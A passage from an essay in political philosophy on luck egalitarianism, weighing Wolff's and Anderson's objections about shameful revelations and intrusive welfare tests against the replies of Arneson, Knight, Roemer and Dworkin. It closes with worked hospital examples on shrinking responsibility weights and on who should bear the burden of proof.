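The British philosopher Jonathan Wolff is more concerned with what claimants have to do to get help. In a passage from *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos* (1998), quoted in Firth's *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?* (2013), he describes someone who is out of work when jobs are plentiful. To qualify for benefits, this person has to show that they lack opportunities other people have. They can't blame a shortage of jobs, so they have to admit to themselves, and then convince an official, that they did their best and failed where others easily succeeded. Wolff calls this a shameful revelation.

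Wolff (1999) accepts the basic luck egalitarian idea of fairness. In *Podium*, a lecture extract printed in The Independent, he retells Aesop's fable of the grasshopper who sings all summer and then begs the ants for corn. He finds it hard to say that justice entitles her to a share. She would have a claim if she had been unable to work or had no land, but somebody has to ask her to find out whether either was true. Wolff thinks that putting such conditions on aid can humiliate people and divide a society, and that a society of equals would have "less inquisitive welfare policies".

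Firth denies that revealing a lack of marketable talent has to be shameful. She argues that we feel ashamed only if we believe we lack a quality that gives a person value in some serious sense. People in an ideal egalitarian society wouldn't believe that marketable talent gives anyone such value, so they could admit to lacking it without shame. They might not even be embarrassed, since they would be telling one suitable official, much as they might tell a doctor about an intimate symptom. Firth grants that many people today would be ashamed, but she takes this as a sign that they don't fully believe in equality, even if they say they do.

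Even if Firth is right about talent, her argument doesn't cover a system that measures effort. She limits it to natural abilities and sets aside traits such as drive and ambition, for which she thinks people can be held responsible. She says it would be far less alarming if lazy people felt ashamed of claiming benefits than if people with learning disabilities did. That might be a fair reply if effort could be measured perfectly, but a system that relies on the existing proxies will also label Dan "lazy", when he spends his evenings caring for his sick father.

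Wolff returned to the subject in 2010. According to Firth, he explored ways to test claimants without humiliating them, such as sensitive interviews combined with counselling. His main conclusion was that things are likely to go badly wrong if a state puts an ideal theory of equality into practice without thinking hard about how it would affect people and the relations between them. Firth considers this obvious, and Wolff himself called it bland. But this conclusion is more useful to someone designing a benefits system than his original claim, because it can be checked. An agency can ask claimants how its interviews made them feel, and change or drop the interviews if the answers are bad.

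### What luck egalitarians say in reply

Luck egalitarians can accept that judging people is disrespectful and still think it is sometimes right, because fairness and respect are separate values. Firth cites Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen for this reply and notes that Cohen and Zofia Stemplowska have answered other objections in a similar way. She distinguishes two versions of it. In one, a society trades fairness against respect, so a hospital might question patients about their habits if enough lives depended on the answers. In the other, fairness applies only where it is compatible with respect, so the hospital could never question patients this way if doing so was disrespectful.

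Firth points out that both versions concede Wolff's main claim, that fairness and respect conflict. The concession matters more to anyone defending luck egalitarianism as an ideal than to a hospital, which has to weigh values against each other all the time. But someone would still have to decide how much unfairness to accept to avoid an insult.

In a reply to Anderson, Arneson (1999) allows that paternalistic laws may always cause some insult and stigma, but argues that they are not disrespectful if they do enough good to outweigh it. In his view, we respect people by treating them according to the moral principles best supported by reasons, so acting on those principles can't be disrespectful, even if they give less weight to someone who caused their own trouble. Anderson would say this assumes what she denies, since she thinks respect helps determine which principles are right.

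Arneson also thinks it is wrong to ignore responsibility. He imagines a mountain rescue team that can reach only one of three groups:

- schoolchildren caught in an unexpected blizzard
- experienced climbers who chose a dangerous route
- tourists who ignored the rangers' warnings and drank during their hike

The risks to the rescuers and the number of lives they can save are the same in each case. The park is about to close, so the decision can't encourage or discourage future visitors. Arneson assumes that the climbers and tourists have weaker claims than the children.

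Most people would probably agree, but partly because the children are young, which Arneson treats as a separate reason to save them. A better test would replace the children with adults caught in the same blizzard, and many people would still save those adults before the drunk tourists. The case is good evidence that responsibility can matter apart from incentives. It gives less support to a system that investigates people, because Arneson stipulates that the rescuers already know the relevant facts.

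Knight, in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* (2005), replies to the charges of stigma and intrusion. He says the state should not compensate a group if the resulting stigma would leave its members worse off. He expects this to rule out payments for ugliness but hardly ever payments for disability. As for intrusion, he thinks asking claimants whether their misfortune was their own fault is no worse than an insurance policy that requires them not to lie. He adds that honest claimants have nothing to be ashamed of and that those who lie have no right to complain.

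The comparison with insurance works for simple questions. If your house is burgled, your insurer may ask whether you had locked the door, and you can answer truthfully without discussing your character. The soldier can't do that when an official asks whether he should have shown stronger resolve, and he may not know the answer. He also can't switch providers, as he could with an insurer, if the state is the only source of help.

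### Roemer's cancer and tuberculosis patients

Roemer says that Anderson and Daniels misunderstand how a government would apply his theory. The government first decides which policies to compare, and it can leave out any that require doctors or officials to pry.

His example is a health ministry that has to divide its budget between cancer, which both rich and poor people get, and tuberculosis, which only the poor get. Healthy living lowers the risk of both diseases, and the poor live less healthily on average. The ministry can limit itself to policies with "horizontal equity", which give everyone with the same disease at the same severity the same treatment, whatever their background or habits.

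A health ministry can direct more money to poor patients by choosing which diseases to fund, without any doctor having to ask whether a patient is rich or poor, or whether they smoke. Suppose 100 rich people and 150 poor people have cancer, and 50 people, all poor, have tuberculosis. If the ministry divides another $1 million equally among the cancer patients, $600,000 goes to the poor. If it spends the money on tuberculosis instead, all of it goes to the poor.

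Roemer favors treating patients alike because it protects their privacy and because they may trust a doctor less if the doctor is also ranking them. He admits that a ministry that used personal information might bring the two groups' life expectancies closer together. Equal treatment also means that poor cancer patients get no more than rich ones. In Roemer and Trannoy's version, a case of tuberculosis gets about 19 times as much as a case of cancer, so a poor patient with cancer would do badly.

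If the ministry does want private information, Roemer would collect it only from a small random sample of patients. Researchers would record these patients' backgrounds and habits, try different treatments, and work out the best policy both with and without the personal details. The ministry could then compare the two results to see how much the details improve the policy. In a country with 100,000 patients, a sample of 500 would mean that 99.5 percent answer no questions. If the details added only two weeks to the life expectancy of the poor, the ministry could stop collecting them.

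This answer is convincing for general policies, but it doesn't work for a system that weights each person separately. Ana and Ben have the same disease at the same stage, so horizontal equity rules out giving them different weights. The sample doesn't help either. Ben probably isn't in it, so the hospital would have to ask him the same private questions before it could apply the findings about smokers to him. Researchers also couldn't use the sample to check whether an estimate of responsibility was right, because they can't observe the true figure for anyone in it.

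Roemer's earlier proposal for smokers has the same problem. He suggested that society's share of a smoker's medical bill should depend on how long the person had smoked compared with others of the same type. To apply it, officials would need to know each patient's smoking history, occupation, class and race, and whether their parents smoked. His reply to Anderson answers the objection for the ministry's policy but not for this proposal.

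### Policies that judge nobody individually

A government that accepts Anderson's objection, or simply doubts its data, has several alternatives to individual estimates.

| Policy | What officials need to know about each person | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Equalise conditions in childhood | Nothing about their conduct | Help for people who have already grown up |
| Compensate types | Their background | Differences between people of the same type |
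| Pay out as if everyone had bought insurance | Whether they have the insured condition | Some ability to distinguish careful people from careless ones |
| Tax risky choices | Nothing | Allowance for people who find it hardest to stop |
| Ignore responsibility | What they need | Extra help for those who tried |

Equalising conditions beforehand avoids most of the difficulty, since nobody needs to judge a five-year-old's effort. Roemer likewise thinks spending on early education should aim solely at equalising children's achievements, while the exam that licenses surgeons should depend entirely on merit, because patients need competent surgeons. Admission to medical school falls in between. If admitting many disadvantaged students lowered the standard of surgery, he would conclude that medical school was too late to correct the injustice and that society should have acted sooner.

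Early action does nothing for Ben, who is already ill. Anderson objects more broadly to what she calls "starting-gate" theories, which guarantee people fair shares only at the beginning. A careful person can start with a fair share, have terrible luck at 40 and end up destitute. Early education is also slow and expensive, so institutions will still have to respond to a generation of adults who missed it.

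Compensating types works for adults and needs no evidence about their conduct. But it gives Dan and Dev equal priority, along with any disadvantaged student who has never studied. Anderson would also object to the message this sends. She criticises Roemer's proposal for smokers because a person who had smoked for eight years and one who had smoked for 25 could receive equal help if each was typical of their type. She thinks he overlooked the message a state sends when it holds different classes of citizens to different standards. A policy that simply gives more to poorer students is less open to this objection, because it sets no standard for how hard anyone should have worked.

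#### Hypothetical insurance

Under Dworkin's approach, the state estimates what insurance people would have bought against a misfortune if they had all been equally likely to suffer it. It then taxes everyone to cover the premiums and pays those who suffer it. Suppose a disability affects one person in 1,000 and costs each of them $40,000 a year. Full cover would cost $40 a year per person, and most people would presumably buy it. An official then needs to confirm only that a claimant has the disability.

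Anderson worries that people might not insure against a very rare disability because it is so unlikely to affect them. Knight, following Dworkin, replies that rare conditions are also cheap to insure against. If the disability in the example affected one person in a million, cover would cost four cents a year.

Another of Anderson's objections is harder to answer. If compensation depends on each person's own attitude to risk, a cautious blind person would get help that a blind person who enjoys risk would not. The state could avoid this by using the average person's preferences for everyone. But Anderson also asks why an insurance purchase that nobody made should determine what citizens owe each other, and using an average doesn't answer that.

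Insurance doesn't entirely remove responsibility. If smokers are more likely to need treatment for lung disease, either they pay higher premiums or non-smokers subsidise them. Knight suggests taxing cigarettes to pay for treatment, and he notes that Anderson's own answer is similar. Ben would have paid a little with every pack, and the hospital could treat him without asking any questions. The tax is fairly easy to collect and gives people a reason to smoke less. But it charges the son of smokers, who started at 15 and has tried to quit six times, as much per pack as someone who took up smoking at 40 on a whim. It also works only for choices that involve a purchase or something else the state can tax, so it couldn't cover the hours Dan didn't study.

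#### Ignoring responsibility

Anderson's alternative, democratic equality, guarantees all law-abiding citizens what they need to live as equals throughout their lives, including medical care. The state doesn't ask why someone needs help. To control costs, it limits the range of goods it guarantees and expects people to take responsibility for everything else. Wolff similarly prefers unconditional benefits.

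This policy is somewhat less fair to people who did try. Firth repeats an example from the philosopher Will Kymlicka, in which two people of equal ability get equal plots of land. One cultivates hers, while the other plays tennis all day and becomes poor. If the state taxes the gardener to support the tennis player, she pays for his leisure. Knight extends the complaint to health care. He finds it incredible that, on Anderson's view, a heavy drinker who has already damaged several donated organs would have the same claim to another as a patient who fell ill through bad luck.

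Knight would have a tax-funded health service treat everyone who urgently needs care and can't pay. He would let the state bill careless patients who can afford it, and stop subsidising people who repeatedly injure themselves through dangerous activities. Officials would then judge far fewer people, but they would still have to decide who had been careless.

Anderson also has some sympathy with the gardener. She criticises the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs for proposing a basic income that would go to surfers who can work but choose not to. She says such an income could be much higher if the state required able-bodied people to do socially useful work. Someone would then have to decide who is able-bodied and what work is useful. Those judgments are less intrusive than deciding whether a soldier should have resisted cigarettes, but Arkansas had to make much the same ones, and thousands of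 people lost their health cover.

### Shrinking the weights

An institution that still wants to use individual estimates can give them less influence when they are less reliable. In the example of Ana and Ben, the hospital multiplied each patient's gain by 1 − 0.5r, where r was their responsibility for being ill. It could instead use

weight = 1 − 0.5 × λ × r

where λ is the reliability of the estimate, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). As λ falls, everyone's weight moves towards 1. Ben would gain ten years from the drug and Ana eight, and the hospital estimates Ben's r at 0.6.

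| Reliability (λ) | Ben's weight | Ben's weighted gain | Ana's weighted gain | Who gets the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 8.0 | Ana |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 7.6 | 8.0 | Ana |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 8.0 | Ben |
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 8.0 | Ben |

Ana gets the drug only if the reliability is above two-thirds. If it is below 0.4, Ben gets the drug even when the hospital estimates that he is fully responsible. The hospital would then have no reason to investigate him, since nothing it found could change the decision.

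Shrinking a person's weight towards equality differs from the usual statistical correction, which shrinks an uncertain estimate towards the group's average. In the earlier example, half of smokers like Ben have a true r of 0.3 and half have 0.9, so the average is 0.6. If the hospital knew nothing else about Ben, the statistical correction would give him an r of 0.6 and Ana would get the drug, whereas shrinking his weight towards equality would give the drug to Ben.

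The hospital's original rule favours the statistical answer. If Ben's true r is 0.3, his weighted gain is 8.5, so wrongly choosing Ana loses 0.5 weighted years. If his true r is 0.9, his weighted gain is 5.5, so wrongly choosing him loses 2.5. The two cases are equally likely, so a hospital that only wanted to minimise the expected loss would choose Ana. To justify choosing Ben, it would have to believe that wrongly reducing someone's weight is more than five times as bad, for each weighted year lost, as wrongly leaving it unchanged. A hospital that took Anderson's objection seriously might well believe that, but statistics can't show that it should.

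Shrinkage is also hard to apply. Nobody knows λ, because nobody can compare the estimates with people's true responsibility. The hospital could ask Ben the same questions twice and find that his answers agree, but this would show only that the estimate is consistent. Estimates could be consistent and still too high for every smoker whose failed attempts to quit are missing from the records.

Some patients' estimates will also be more reliable than others'. Suppose two smokers both have an estimate of 0.6, but one has detailed records with a reliability of 0.8 and the other has patchy records with a reliability of 0.4. Their weights are 0.76 and 0.88, so only the second would get the drug ahead of Ana. The first man's records are detailed because he kept his appointments and told his doctor the truth, so the hospital would be penalising him for doing so.

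If the drug would help Ana and Ben equally, shrinkage doesn't protect Ben, because the hospital would still give it to Ana on any positive estimate, even one with a reliability of only 0.1. The hospital could use a lottery when the weighted gains are close, but it would have to decide what counts as close.

Shrinking the weights weakens incentives as well. With a reliability of 0.5, a fully responsible patient loses a quarter of the normal weight instead of half. This probably matters little for smoking, because lung disease deters people more than a lower place in the queue does. It could matter more for study or job searching, if people knew the system would hardly distinguish between those who tried and those who didn't.

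### Who has to prove it

An institution could also give everyone full weight unless there is good evidence that they are responsible for their situation. The burden of proof would then fall on whoever wants to reduce a person's weight.

How much evidence to require depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the example where Ben's true r is either 0.3 or 0.9, the hospital can work out how sure it should be that r is 0.9 before choosing Ana.

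| How bad it is to reduce a weight wrongly, compared with wrongly leaving it alone | Probability required |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 17% |
| 5 times as bad | 50% |
| 45 times as bad | 90% |

So a hospital that insists on being 90 percent sure treats a wrongful reduction as 45 times as bad, for each weighted year lost. These figures depend on the example, but any standard of proof implies a comparison like this.

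Arkansas put the burden of proof on claimants. Reversing it would help the people who find it most painful or difficult to explain themselves. A student with a violent partner could keep quiet about it without losing priority. Wolff's unemployed claimant would not have to prove that he lacks talent, because the benefits office would have to show that he hadn't tried.

The office might then investigate him more aggressively, since it could no longer win by default. To prevent this, lawmakers could limit the office to evidence it already has or to a few specific questions. It could then reduce someone's weight only in flagrant cases, such as a man who has turned down several suitable jobs in writing. Anderson would still object to the judgment, but far fewer people would face it.

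An institution could also evade the burden of proof by giving bonuses instead of penalties. If the hospital can't lower Ben's weight from 1 to 0.70, it might raise Ana's from 1 to 1.43 to reward her for never smoking. Ana's weighted gain would then be 11.4 against Ben's 10, and she would get the drug, just as if the hospital had penalised him. The burden of proof therefore has to apply to any difference between two people's weights, regardless of whose weight the institution says it is adjusting.

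That protects Ben at Ana's expense. The hospital would have to show that his responsibility was above 0.4, and no record could show that. Ben would get the drug because it would give him two more years than it would give Ana. Ana could complain that avoiding cigarettes all her life had counted for nothing, and the hospital could only reply that it had no fair way to count it.
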